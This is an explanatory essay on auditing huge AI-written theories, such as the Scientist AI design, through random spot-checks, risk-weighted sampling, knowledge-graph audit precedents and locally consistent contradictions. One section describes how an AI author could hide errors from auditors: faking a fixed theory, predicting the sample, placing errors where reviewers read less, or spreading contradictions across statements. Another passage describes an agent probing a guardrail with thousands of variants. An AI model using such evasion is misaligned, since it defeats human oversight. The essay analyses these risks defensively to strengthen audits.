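# Overseeing AI-written theories that are too large to read in full: spot-checks, queries, summaries and local explanations

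## What is an unsurveyable AI theory, and why would a safe-by-design system produce one?

A theory-outputting AI produces an explicit set of statements about how the world works, in plain language or formal notation, separate from the neural network that wrote them. Today's language models instead store what they have learned in a vast array of numerical weights, which nobody can read like a textbook. Some proposals for safer AI would therefore have the system write down its knowledge so that people can check it before they rely on it.

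A theory is unsurveyable when it is too large or intricate for any person, or any team in the time available, to read and grasp as a whole. A useful theory of medicine could easily be that large. People could still inspect parts of it and question the system that wrote it, but any conclusions about the rest would be inferences from those parts and answers.

### An AI that explains and does not act

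In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed design of this kind, which they call Scientist AI. They worry about AI agents, which they describe as combining intelligence, goals and some means of acting on the world, because current training methods can produce agents that deceive people or pursue goals nobody gave them. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and its only action would be to output probabilities. It would also start afresh for each question, with no memory of earlier ones.

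The design has two components. The world model takes in observations and generates theories that would explain them. It does not settle on a single theory; it gives every candidate a weight, which rises with how well the theory fits the observations and falls with how long the theory is. Bengio and colleagues use no equations, but the rule they describe is a standard one. For a theory T and data D,

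P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−L(T)) × P(D | T)

where L(T) is the length of the theory in bits and P(D | T) is the probability of the data if the theory is true. If two theories fit equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the weight of the shorter.

The inference machine works out what the theories imply. It takes a question X, with its context, and a candidate answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X. Ideally, this probability would be a weighted average over all possible theories. No computer can go through them all, so a neural network is trained to approximate the average, using examples that the world model can generate in any quantity. Bengio and colleagues compare this split between world model and inference machine to Go, where the rules fit on a page of code but playing well takes a large neural network.

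The Scientist AI proposal is meant to produce a theory that people can read, but it doesn't promise the same for the network. A core requirement is that "humans understand *why* it produces certain statements or decisions". The main reason given for expecting this is the preference for brevity, which in human science has led to concise causal mechanisms written in mathematics or ordinary language. Scientist AI theories should take a similar form, a graph in which each statement connects only to the few others that directly cause it. When the system explains an answer, it would give a summary first, and a person or another AI could then keep asking why any step holds, much as scientists do when they review each other's work. The answer itself "will generally remain uninterpretable", as it does when a physicist who knows the equations of fluid flow judges by eye how a stream will run.

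### Why readable parts do not make a readable whole

This promise concerns the form of the statements but not their number. Bengio and colleagues set no limit on the length of a theory, because a limit might exclude the true one. The exponential penalty on length is weaker than it may seem, because it applies to each statement once, while the gain in fit accumulates over every observation the statement helps to explain. Suppose a new statement adds 1,000 bits to the theory, and there are a million observations. The gain outweighs the penalty if the statement makes each observation just 0.07 percent more probable, because 1.0007 to the power of one million exceeds 2 to the power of 1,000. The penalty removes padding, but a theory can keep growing as long as there is data to explain and some regularity left to describe.

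The same preference for brevity also affects how the theory is divided. Bengio and colleagues expect it to favour "a large number of simpler and specialized causal mechanisms", each with as few variables as possible. Dividing knowledge this finely makes each mechanism easier to read, but it also increases the number of mechanisms and of connections between them.

Limited computing power also leads to many local theories in place of one short theory of everything. In principle the equations of quantum physics cover all of chemistry, but nobody can calculate with them for large molecules. Bengio and colleagues point out that the inference machine would make poor predictions from a theory that takes too much computation to use, and that such a theory would lose weight. The approximations of chemistry would replace it, along with the concepts of biology for larger systems, each valid only in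 its own domain.

A theory can be small compared with the text that trains a language model and still be too long for a person to read. Bengio and colleagues stress how compact the laws of physics are, and how small Wikipedia, or even the whole scientific literature, is beside that training text. They use the comparison to argue that a system which learns theories needs less real-world data, but nobody could read all of Wikipedia in a working life. The best theories may still turn out to be short, and a system confined to one narrow field might well produce one that a specialist could finish in a week. But one of the main uses Bengio and colleagues have in mind is a guardrail, which estimates whether an action proposed by another AI would cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. They want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, and to foresee the harms of a general-purpose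 agent, its theory has to cover a great deal of the world.

Some of the parts may not be readable either. A mechanism could contain a complicated numerical formula, and as a last resort the world model could write out the parameters of a small machine-learning predictor as a theory. Bengio and colleagues also allow that imperfect training could leave slight inconsistencies in how the parts fit together, which a person reading one part at a time would be unlikely to notice. And because the inference machine averages over competing theories, someone who asks to see "the theory" behind an answer would get only one of several.

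All of this is a projection from a design. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, researchers had tried the methods for generating weighted theories only in narrow domains, on theories short enough for a network much smaller than those of the leading AI systems to handle. We don't yet know whether the methods scale. If they don't, the ambitious kind of Scientist AI can't be built as designed, and the problem of unsurveyable theories doesn't arise.

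### Surveyability

The term comes from the philosophy of mathematics, where people had to decide how to treat arguments no one could read long before modern AI. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked in 1937 that a proof must be surveyable, and Floyd, in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and "Surveyability"*, takes him to have been reworking ideas of the logicians Gottlob Frege, David Hilbert and Alan Turing. He may have meant something fairly modest. On Felix Mühlhölzer's reading, which Floyd (2023) discusses in *"Surveyability" in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing*, a proof is surveyable if people can easily reproduce it and decide with certainty whether something is a copy of it, whether or not they understand the mathematics. Without good notation, people can't do this even for short expressions, since nobody can tell a row of ten strokes from a row of eleven at a glance. A large theory in plain sentences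 does tolerably well by this standard, at least with a computer's help, since anyone can copy the file and have a program compare the copies character by character.

Thomas Tymoczko required more of surveyability in a 1979 paper. His example was the proof of the four-colour theorem that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced in 1976. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share one. Appel and Haken assumed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of more than a thousand configurations, and that none of these can occur in a smallest such map, which is a contradiction. Only a computer could work through all the cases.

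*Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs Tymoczko's argument. Traditionally, a proof is convincing, surveyable and formalisable. The four-colour proof is convincing and formalisable, but people can't survey it because no one could verify its calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians' confidence in it therefore rests on their confidence in a computer, which is an empirical matter, so Tymoczko concluded that the theorem was the first known by something like experiment.

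Paul Teller objected in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. An argument that no one can follow is still a proof if it is correct. Likewise, a theory about the world isn't false just because it is too large to read, but its size changes the grounds on which people may believe it. Dag Prawitz, writing in 2008, agreed with Tymoczko that the four-color theorem rests partly on empirical grounds, but added that a computer's report of having found a proof can deserve more trust than a mathematician's. That reply is fair when people understand the program and can rerun it, as Appel said any worried reader could do with his. It applies poorly to an AI that outputs theories, because people hoped to check the AI's reliability by reading what it wrote.

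Secco and Pereira also show that Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean taking in the whole proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it line by line. He conceded that a full printout of the computer's work would be of little use to mathematicians. Bassler (2006), in *The surveyability of mathematical proof*, clears this up by distinguishing local surveyability, the ability to follow each step, from global surveyability, which Secco and Pereira explain as the ability to grasp why the steps together are enough to prove the theorem. Lamberov (2024), in *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof*, adds an intermediate, "mesoscopic" kind, in which a reader grasps elementary steps in groups.

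A theory about the world is locally surveyable if a reader can follow each statement, and globally surveyable if a reader can grasp how all the statements make up the whole. The Scientist AI design is meant to produce theories that are close to locally surveyable, but it includes no argument that they would be globally surveyable.

The analogy with proof makes AI theories look easier to check than they are. Each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check every step, and if all of them pass, the theorem follows whether or not anybody grasps the whole. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, describes this as the gap between certifying that a conclusion follows and explaining why it holds. No comparable program exists for a statement such as "this compound damages the liver in patients over seventy",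 because its truth depends on evidence that someone has to judge. Losing a grasp of the whole may therefore be more serious for an empirical theory than for a proof.

### A theory of one million statements

If a theory has one million statements and a competent person can read each in one minute, one reader would need about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight working years, to read them all.

That is small compared with some existing artefacts. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) describes the formal version of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The informal argument fills a few hundred printed pages, and the formal one expands to hundreds of millions of elementary steps. Yu and Jia reckon that a mathematician reading a thousand steps an hour, which they call a generous pace, would need centuries to read a proof of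 this size once. The computer-made certificate for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem takes up roughly 200 terabytes, and in 2026 machine-written proofs continued to grow beyond what people can read. Yu and Jia also suspect that such proofs are harder to summarise than even the longest human proofs, because automated provers often produce chains of steps with little discernible structure. A Scientist AI theory might be easier to summarise, since its graph of causes would at least give a reader somewhere to start.

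A hundred readers could split the eight years of reading and finish in about a month. But each would have read only one percent of the theory, and a single reader would have seen both statements in only about one in a hundred of the pairs that might conflict.

The lone reader who takes the eight years avoids that problem. Having followed every statement, this reader finds the theory fully locally surveyable, but still could not work out exactly what it implies about a new drug. The answer may depend on thousands of statements, some of them read seven years earlier, and on how their probabilities combine. Even perfect memory would not be enough, because no computer can work out the exact answer either. The design therefore uses a neural network to approximate it.

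Even so, a full reading would be worth a good deal:

- It would find errors. In the 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, a student of electrical engineering, made an independent check of details of the four-colour proof and found a mistake. Appel and Haken classed it as one that did not threaten the result, but nobody could have classed it before someone had found it.
- It would turn up contradictions, provided that the same person read both of the conflicting statements and still remembered one of them on reaching the other.
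- It would catch odd definitions. If a medical theory defines "harm" as injury that appears within thirty days, every statement about harm in it may be true, and a doctor who has not read the definition will misunderstand them all.
- It would bring dangerous content to light, such as a route to a weapon. Bengio and colleagues also consider theories that encode hidden goals along with their explanations. They think these unlikely, because the extra instructions would add length and lower the weight, but they call for more research on the point. Reading everything would be the direct way to look.

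A full reading also supports claims of absence. Someone who has carefully read every statement can say that the theory contains no recipe for a nerve agent, but someone who has read only a tenth of it needs a further argument to rule one out in the rest.

Since nobody will read the whole theory, oversight has to rely on four partial substitutes. In a spot-check, people review a sample of fragments, which are pieces of the theory small enough for one person to read and judge. In a query, someone asks the system what its theory implies in a given case, and the inference machine works out an answer. A hierarchical summary is a tree of summaries in which each level condenses the one below, with the theory's own statements at the bottom. A local explanation is an account of why the system gave a particular answer.

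## How much can people learn by reading a random sample of the theory?

A spot-check is the simplest of these substitutes for a full reading. Reviewers draw statements from the theory at random, judge each one right or wrong, and use the results to estimate how many of the unread statements are wrong. In the running example, one person can read 3,000 of the million statements in fifty hours.

### What a clean sample rules out

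Suppose a fraction p of the statements are wrong. A random statement is then right with probability 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p)^n, so long as the sample is a small part of the theory. Reviewers who have found no errors can ask how large p could be before their clean sample would be a surprising piece of luck. If they count anything less likely than 5 percent as too surprising, the limit is where

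(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean statements, reviewers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.1 percent of the theory's statements are wrong. But 0.1 percent of a million is 1,000, so a spotless sample still leaves room for up to 1,000 wrong statements.

*Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (2025) explains that the 95 percent describes the procedure and not the one sample in hand. A theory with 1,000 wrong statements would pass this audit about one time in twenty, and reviewers with a clean sample can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

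The guarantee comes almost entirely from the random draw. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) study how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from a partial check, and they separate what the checked items establish from what the sampling adds. By themselves, 3,000 correct statements show only that those 3,000 are correct, so the accuracy of the whole theory could be anything from 0.3 to 100 percent. Reviewers who found their 3,000 by browsing, or who let the AI pick them, could not narrow that range.

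The length of the theory does not appear in the formula. Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, simulated audits of knowledge graphs, which are databases of short facts such as "Albert Einstein married Mileva Marić", and likewise found that the work an audit took hardly depended on the size of the graph, even with 130 million facts. Showing that at most 0.1 percent of statements are wrong would therefore take no larger a sample for a theory of a billion statements than for a theory of a million, although 0.1 percent of a billion is a million wrong statements.

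A percentage is little help against a critical error, a single wrong statement or definition that changes an answer on which safety depends. If there is just one, the chance that a random sample includes it is simply the share of the theory that people read. For 3,000 statements that is 0.3 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of drawing it, reviewers must read 950,000 statements, which saves only 5 percent of the effort of reading everything. The picture improves quickly as errors become more common:

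| Wrong statements among one million | Statements to read for a 95% chance of drawing at least one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950,000 | 15,800 hours |
| 10 | 259,000 | 4,300 hours |
| 100 | 29,500 | 490 hours |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |

The last row is the rule of three read backwards.

Many samples will contain errors. If reviewers find three errors among 3,000 statements, the limit rises from 3/n to about 7.75/n, or nearly 2,600 wrong statements in the theory, and correcting those three hardly changes it. The errors may be more useful as evidence of how the theory went wrong. If all three come from misreading the same kind of clinical trial, people can search the theory for every statement that rests on such a trial, and they may remove hundreds of errors outside the sample. The corrected theory then needs a fresh sample, because the corrections could have introduced new errors.

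### Reviewers who miss errors

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong statement they read. If they notice 70 percent of them, they find errors at a rate of 0.7p per statement, and the limit becomes 3/(0.7n). When a reviewer has read 3,000 statements and noticed no errors, up to about 1,430 statements in the theory could be wrong, instead of 1,000.

That is a fairly small loss, but the effect on the search for a critical error is larger. A reviewer who reads all one million statements has only a 70 percent chance of catching the error, so one reviewer can't reach 95 percent by reading more. Three such reviewers would catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3 percent, if their misses were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a wrong statement that fits a common belief in the field is likely to get past all three.

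Auditors can measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting errors. They take statements they know are right, alter some to make them wrong, mix these unmarked into the reviewer's pile, and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 70 out of 100, the best estimate is 70 percent, but with only 100 trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 78 percent. A cautious auditor would use 60 percent, which raises the limit in the running example to about 1,670 wrong statements.

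Reviewers also reject statements that are right. Choi and colleagues correct for both kinds of mistake with a method that goes back to medical screening, where doctors estimate how common a disease is from a test that sometimes gives the wrong result. They apply it to AI judges, but the arithmetic is the same for a person:

share of statements that are right = (q − a) / (s − a)

Here the reviewer passes a share q of all statements, s of the right ones and a of the wrong ones. If a reviewer passes 99 percent of right statements, 30 percent of wrong ones, and 98.5 percent of the sample, the formula gives 0.685/0.69, so about 99.3 percent of the statements are right. The reviewer rejected 1.5 percent of the statements, but only about 0.7 percent are wrong, and roughly two in three rejections were false alarms. A second look at the rejected statements can identify the false alarms, but it won't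 catch the wrong statements that the reviewer passed.

The correction works only if the test items resemble the real ones, as Choi and colleagues note. Planted errors may not, because people tend to invent errors of the kind that people notice. Auditors who catch 70 percent of planted errors may therefore catch a much smaller share of the AI's own. They could instead plant genuine errors that experts had found earlier in the same system's output. These would be more realistic, but they would still exclude any errors the experts had missed.

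A second AI could read all one million statements, but measuring how often it errs may take people as much work as checking a sample of the statements themselves. Choi and colleagues compared 56 pairings of AI systems on each of two sets of exam questions, with one system judging the other's answers. Measuring the judge took fewer human labels than auditing the answers directly in only 6 pairings on the text questions, and in none on the questions that included images. In a good theory, where nearly every statement is right, a judge that accepts nearly everything will look accurate while hardly separating right statements from wrong ones.

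In *GRID* (2026), three people reviewed 378 verdicts by an AI judge on knowledge graphs built from computer-security texts. They agreed with 86 percent of the verdicts, but rejected 12.4 percent of the facts that the judge had accepted. They recorded their views by agreeing or disagreeing with the judge, which may have made them more likely to agree.

### Reading more where an error would do more harm

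In stratified sampling, auditors divide the theory into parts, called strata, draw a random sample from each, and weight each result by that stratum's share of the theory. The division can be crude, because the estimates remain valid as long as the draw within each stratum is random. Choi and colleagues sorted AI systems' answers by the systems' stated confidence, and their estimates remained valid even though many of the systems were badly overconfident.

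The precision of an audit depends partly on how auditors divide their reading among strata, or groups of answers. In a simulated audit of the language model GPT-5.5, the true score on the text questions was 80.54 percent. With 200 human labels divided equally among the strata, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points. Dividing the labels in proportion to each stratum's size reduced it to 2.46 points, close to the 2.41 points of the best possible allocation. Equal division did worse because most answers fell into a few strata, so too many labels went to the small ones.

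Proportional shares suit someone who wants the average. A safety auditor may prefer risk-weighted sampling and read more where an error would do more harm. Suppose that 20,000 of the million statements concern doses, toxins and other matters where a mistake could kill, and that the auditor can read 3,000 statements in total. If every statement that the auditor reads is correct, the rule of three gives these limits, each with 95 percent confidence:

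| | High-risk stratum (20,000 statements) | Everything else (980,000 statements) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample: statements read | about 60 | about 2,940 |
| Wrong statements still possible | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Risk-weighted sample: statements read | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong statements still possible | 30 | 2,940 |

The same fifty hours of reading lower the upper limit on the number of high-risk errors from 1,000 to 30, but loosen the limit on other errors. If the high-risk stratum contains a single critical error, the chance of drawing it rises from 0.3 percent to 10 percent. A person could also read that whole stratum in about two months, which would be sensible.

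This assumes that the critical error is in the high-risk stratum, where the auditor expects it. If the error is among the other 980,000 statements, risk-weighting lowers the chance of drawing it from 0.3 percent to 0.1 percent. Risk-weighting still improves the overall chance whenever the probability that the error lies in the high-risk stratum is more than 2 percent, the stratum's share of the theory. Even a rough idea of where the critical error is likely to be should put that probability above 2 percent.

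Deciding who should do the sorting is harder. Sorting a million statements by hand would mean reading them all, so a program, the AI that wrote the theory, or people guided by a summary they can trust would have to do it. A search for doses and toxins would miss the thirty-day definition of "harm", even though it affects every high-risk statement that uses the word.

A natural fix is to give more weight to statements that many others depend on. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, tested a similar idea on knowledge graphs built by language models. In their simulated audits, a reviewer could check either one fact or one entity, such as a person or a company, that many facts share. A simple rule ranked the entities by the probability of an error times the number of facts that mention them. On two graphs that combined many documents,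 this rule left more errors than checking facts one at a time. The difference was 3.1 percent of the initially wrong facts on one graph and 4.0 percent on the other.

The rule overvalued partial repairs. If a fact names the wrong company and also gets the relationship wrong, correcting only the company leaves the fact wrong. When Lin and colleagues counted only the facts that a review would repair completely, the plan did slightly better than fact-by-fact review on new data, by 1.2 to 1.8 points. The simulation assumed that reviewers repair everything they check, so the real gains may be smaller. Scores that multiply risk by reach can be worse than no scores at all, so they should be used carefully on a theory of a million statements.

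### Audits of machine-built knowledge bases

Nobody has audited a theory like the one Bengio and colleagues propose. The nearest precedent is in knowledge graphs, which researchers have audited by sampling for years.

YAGO is a large knowledge graph built automatically, mostly from Wikipedia. In the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Evaluation of the YAGO3 Accuracy*, people judged 4,412 facts and found 98.07 percent of them correct. According to Rebele (2017), fifteen participants worked over two months and covered 76 kinds of fact, which together include 60 million facts. The institute also gives a more cautious estimate of 95 percent, plus or minus 4, which weights the kinds of fact and allows for small samples.

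The breakdown by kind is more informative than the total. All 38 of the sampled places of death were correct, but only 157 of 177 mottoes were, or 88.7 percent. The samples are very small for the largest groups. Reviewers checked 46 of the 27 million labels, which give the names of things, and found no mistakes. By the rule of three, as many as 6.5 percent of the labels, or nearly 1.8 million, could be wrong.

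Gao and colleagues used far less labour on a graph of 2.65 million facts about films and television. They checked 174 random facts and estimated the accuracy at 88 percent, within 5 points at 95 percent confidence. Small samples can mislead when accuracy is high. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, describe an auditor who draws thirty facts from a graph that is 90 percent accurate and finds all thirty correct, which happens about one time in 24. The usual textbook formula then gives a margin of error of zero, so the auditor stops checking and wrongly concludes that the graph is perfect. The Wilson interval, a better formula, gives a range of 89 to 100 percent, and the rule of three gives nearly the same range.

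Reviewers spend much of their time working out what a fact is about. Marchesin and Silvello, using measurements by Gao and colleagues, allow 45 seconds to identify the person or thing and 25 seconds to check each fact about it. Checking five facts therefore takes nearly six minutes if they are about five different people, but less than three if they are all about one. For this reason, Gao and colleagues drew people and films at random and checked a few facts about each, which cut the reviewing time for the film graph from 3.5 hours to 1.4. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) applies the same sampling designs to checking whether software has linked the names in a text to the right database entries.

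Reviewers of an AI theory could likewise read small groups of connected statements, but they would learn less than the number of statements suggests, because errors often occur together. Marchesin and Silvello adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of facts in a group and ρ is the correlation in correctness between facts in the same group. With groups of five and ρ at 0.5, the divisor is 3. A sample of 3,000 statements with no errors would then count as only 1,000, and up to 3,000 of the million could be wrong.

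These precedents are easier than the case of an AI theory for two reasons. First, the reviewers could look up the answer. In an audit of an earlier version of YAGO, each reviewer only had to compare a fact with the Wikipedia page the software had taken it from. There is no such page for a claim that a compound damages the liver in patients over seventy. Reading that claim takes a minute, but judging it could take an expert an hour or more with the medical literature. At an hour each, 3,000 statements would take one expert a year and a half of full-time work.

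Marchesin and Silvello ran into this problem with DisGeNET, a graph of nearly three million facts about genes and diseases. Checking these facts takes so much expertise that they could not afford a manual audit, so they tested their methods on artificial labels. DisGeNET is probably closer to a useful theory of medicine than YAGO is.

The other difference is that YAGO's builders used fairly predictable software on well-structured pages. Lin and colleagues asked four language models to extract facts from 500 documents, and tried one model with two different prompts. Among the facts they could check against the reference answers, the best set-up got 52.8 percent right and the worst 27.4 percent. Between 10 and 19 percent of the extracted facts could not be checked, and if all of those were wrong, the best figure would be 46 percent. Stronger models existed by then, and the reference answers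 may omit some true facts, so these numbers are a poor guide to how future systems would perform. But they are a reason for auditors not to start by assuming YAGO's 95 percent.

### Can the author hide an error from the sample?

The theory's author might also want a wrong statement to survive. If every statement is equally likely to be selected, the author gains nothing by choosing where to put the wrong one, because reviewers have a 0.3 percent chance of selecting it wherever it is. This protection works only if the theory is fixed before anyone draws the sample and the author can't predict the draw.

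Either condition could fail without reviewers noticing. If the system writes out statements only when reviewers ask for them, there is no fixed theory to sample, and it could supply a sound statement every time. If it can predict the random numbers, it knows which 997,000 statements nobody will read. Both problems are easy to fix. The developer can give a full copy of the theory to an outside party and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that in practice changes if anyone alters a single character. The sample can then be drawn with dice, or with another source of randomness that neither the developer nor the system can predict.

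Sampling a theory that keeps growing takes more care. For knowledge graphs, Gao and colleagues treat each batch of additions as a new stratum, keep the results of the earlier audit, and sample only the new facts. This is sound when the old facts stay the same, but additions to a theory can change what its old statements mean. If a new batch redefines "harm", the earlier results no longer apply to thousands of statements that reviewers have already passed. Sampling is also more complicated for Scientist AI because it averages over competing theories, and an error-free sample from one theory is no evidence about the others.

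Risk-weighting makes an error's position matter again, because an author who knows which statements count as high-risk can put the error among the others, which reviewers read less. Reviewers can reduce this advantage by keeping the risk groups secret until the theory is final and by always reading some statements from each group.

Even when auditors take every precaution, an author can get errors past a uniform sample by making only a few. A single critical error has a 99.7 percent chance of going unread. The author can also make errors that reviewers accept. The reviewers' catch rate on planted errors will then be higher than their catch rate on the author's errors, and the limit of 3/(0.7n) will be too low. Or the author could spread a contradiction over many statements, so that no single statement in the sample looks wrong.

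### When is average accuracy enough?

In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) imagines an AI that writes 100 research papers a day, 99 of them entirely correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the flawed one, and checking a paper at the frontier of research may be nearly as hard as writing it. He argues that even 99.999 percent accuracy would not help, because he still couldn't tell a correct paper from a flawed one without checking.

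Kontorovich expects the reply that human mathematicians make mistakes too, perhaps in more than one paper in a hundred. Readers of human papers learn to judge reliability from the quality of the exposition, the handling of awkward cases and the plausibility of the claims, but they have few ways to tell apart 100 papers a day from a single machine.

The objection applies to any sample of an AI theory, because a sample can be used to estimate the error rate but doesn't show where the remaining errors are. How serious this is depends on how the theory's statements combine. Kontorovich calculates that an argument of 1,000 steps, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being right, has a 0.004 percent chance of being right throughout. If only 0.1 percent of the statements in the running example's theory are wrong, and the errors are scattered at random, an answer that needs 500 statements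 to be right still has a 39 percent chance of including a wrong one.

But a mistake usually does less damage in a theory about the world than in a proof. A theory can have the wrong dose for one drug and still be right about another, and a prediction may draw on several lines of evidence, so that one mistake shifts a probability a little without reversing the answer. I think Kontorovich's conclusion is right for mathematics but too strong for many other uses. Suppose a drug company uses a theory to choose 100 compounds out of 10,000 for laboratory tests. A wrong statement leads to some wasted tests or a missed candidate, and the tests catch most of the bad choices. The company needs to know the theory's average accuracy, which it can estimate with a week of sampling.

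Average accuracy is not enough when a single error can do irreversible harm, or when people rely on some statements far more than others. A doctor might consult the statements on common drug interactions every day and the rest hardly ever, but a uniform sample counts every statement equally. If the errors are concentrated in the common interactions, a theory that is 99.9 percent accurate could mislead doctors about many patients. Auditors can allow for uneven use by sampling statements in proportion to how often past answers relied on them.

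That remedy fails if someone is looking for the errors. Suppose Scientist AI, used as a guardrail, wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand. If an agent proposes harmful plans rarely and without regard to the guardrail's weaknesses, few will get through. But an agent that needs only one approval could try 10,000 variations of a harmful plan, and about ten would be approved if the mistakes are independent.

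## Can every fragment look right while the theory as a whole is wrong?

In a spot-check, a reader judges whether each statement is right or wrong by itself. But some faults lie in how statements fit together, so a careful reader may find nothing wrong in any one fragment.

### A ring of statements

A theory could make n statements about n yes-or-no facts, x1 to xn, such as whether each of n compounds is safe. The statements are x1 = x2, x2 = x3, and so on, ending with "xn differs from x1". One might be "compound 7 is safe exactly if compound 8 is". The statements before the last imply that all n facts are the same, which the last contradicts. If any one statement is removed, though, the rest can all be true.

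In *Contextuality*, Abramsky (2020) uses this ring as an example of information that is consistent piece by piece but inconsistent as a whole. He compares such cases to the Penrose tribar, a drawing of three beams joined at right angles to form a triangle. Any two beams and their joint could exist as a solid object, but the whole figure could not.

A reader who has seen all but one statement of the ring therefore has no evidence of the contradiction. If the theory has one million statements and the ring has 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about three statements from the ring. Even if the contradiction involves only three statements, only about one such sample in 37 million will contain all three.

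The probabilities that Scientist AI gives may not reveal the problem either. Abramsky shows that if N statements can't all be true, their probabilities add up to at most N − 1. So 1,000 statements that can't all be true can each have a probability of 99.9 percent, and reviewers who check them one at a time will find every one well supported.

The ring is still a fairly mild fault. Perhaps only one statement in the million is false, and deleting one statement removes the contradiction. If the theory is in formal notation, a computer can find the contradiction by following the links around the ring.

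### Contradictions with no single bad link

Other contradictions appear only when all the fragments are considered together. Suppose a million countries trade with one another, and each reports that it exported exactly one more shipment than it imported. No single report looks odd. But every shipment that leaves one country arrives in another, so total exports must equal total imports, and the reports can't all be true.

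*A Lower Bound for Testing 3-Colorability in Bounded-degree Graphs* (Bogdanov, Obata and Trevisan, 2002) uses the same arithmetic to build a logical theory. In trading terms, each country has d neighbours and sends each of them one shipment or none. If the network is well connected, any half of the reports can be true together, because the other countries can absorb the surplus. Yet at least one report in d + 1 must be false, or one in eleven if each country has ten neighbours, so deleting a thousand reports from a large theory would not make the rest consistent.

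Such contradictions can also arise by chance. Mathematicians study them in random formulas, which are made up of statements called clauses. Each clause uses "or" to join three claims about randomly chosen facts, as in "compound A is toxic, or B is not toxic, or C is toxic". A clause is false for only one of the eight combinations of its three facts, so a random guess at the facts makes it true seven times in eight.

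Suppose a theory consists of a million such clauses about 100,000 facts. There are 2^100,000 ways the facts could be, and each satisfies every clause with probability (7/8)^1,000,000. Multiplying these gives the expected number that satisfy the whole theory, about 2^(−92,600), so the theory is almost certainly contradictory.

Small groups of clauses are different because they are spread over many facts. If every group a reader could pick mentions at least as many facts as it has clauses, each clause can be matched with its own fact, and settling that fact the right way makes the clause true. *Random 3CNF formulas elude the Lovasz theta function* uses this argument for random formulas. In the example, counting the possible exceptions shows that any 1,000 of the million clauses can almost certainly be true together, however the reader chooses them. The clauses in a random sample of 30,000,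 which would take 500 hours to read, can almost certainly be true together too.

Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved the general theorem in 1988, and Achlioptas, Naor and Peres restate it in *On the Maximum Satisfiability of Random Formulas*. Their version covers random formulas with k facts in each clause, where k is at least 3, and more than 2^k ln 2 clauses per fact, which is about 5.5 when k is 3. It concerns resolution, a basic method of proof that combines two clauses at a time into a new one. As the number of facts n grows, the probability approaches 1 that every resolution proof of the contradiction contains at least (1 + ε)^n clauses, where ε is a positive number that depends on the number of clauses per fact.

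*Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (2024) explains that a key step in such arguments is showing that every subset of up to some constant times n clauses can be true together. *Revisiting average case complexity of multilevel syllogistic* (2026) gives a machine-checked version of the combinatorial part of the proof. *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (2026) finds the same pattern, in which the parts are consistent but the whole is contradictory, in formulas whose clauses get longer as the number of facts increases.

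Every way of settling the facts makes many clauses in these random formulas false. With only ten clauses per fact, as in the example, at least 20,000 of the million clauses must be false. Results from Achlioptas and colleagues imply that 258 clauses per fact are enough to raise the share of false clauses to at least a tenth, however the facts are settled. As the density rises further, the smallest achievable share approaches an eighth, and the subsets that are sure to be consistent get smaller. That share never exceeds an eighth, because the average way of settling the facts makes seven eighths of the clauses true.

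But if 20,000 clauses are false, reviewers who can look up the facts would find about 60 of them in a random sample of 3,000 clauses. The contradiction stays hidden only from reviewers who can judge whether statements are consistent with each other but not whether they are true. Reviewers can't judge whether a statement is true when it concerns a cause that nobody has observed, and Bengio and colleagues intend Scientist AI to reason about such causes.

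### How much of the theory must someone read?

Bogdanov and colleagues also prove a limit on readers who look for signs of trouble short of an actual contradiction. For every α > 0, there are constants c and δ > 0 such that the following holds for formulas with n facts, three facts to a clause, and no fact in more than c clauses. Any method that tells consistent formulas from those in which every way of settling the facts breaks at least about 1/8 − α of the clauses must read at least δn entries, even if it needs to be right only two times out of three.

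The proof compares two theories made of statements such as "an odd number of facts 12, 57 and 803 are true". To write the consistent theory, someone picks a state of the world at random and records whether each chosen triple of facts contains an odd or even number of true ones. The other theory uses the same triples, but a coin toss determines whether each statement says odd or even, so nearly half its statements will be false whatever the world is like.

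Bogdanov and colleagues choose the triples so that, among any δn statements, none follows from the others. Someone who reads that many statements of the consistent theory therefore sees odds and evens that are statistically identical to coin tosses. More intelligence or computing power would not help, because the fragments contain no information about which theory they came from. Each odd-or-even statement translates into four clauses, exactly one of which is false when the statement is false, so if half the statements are false, an eighth of the clauses are.

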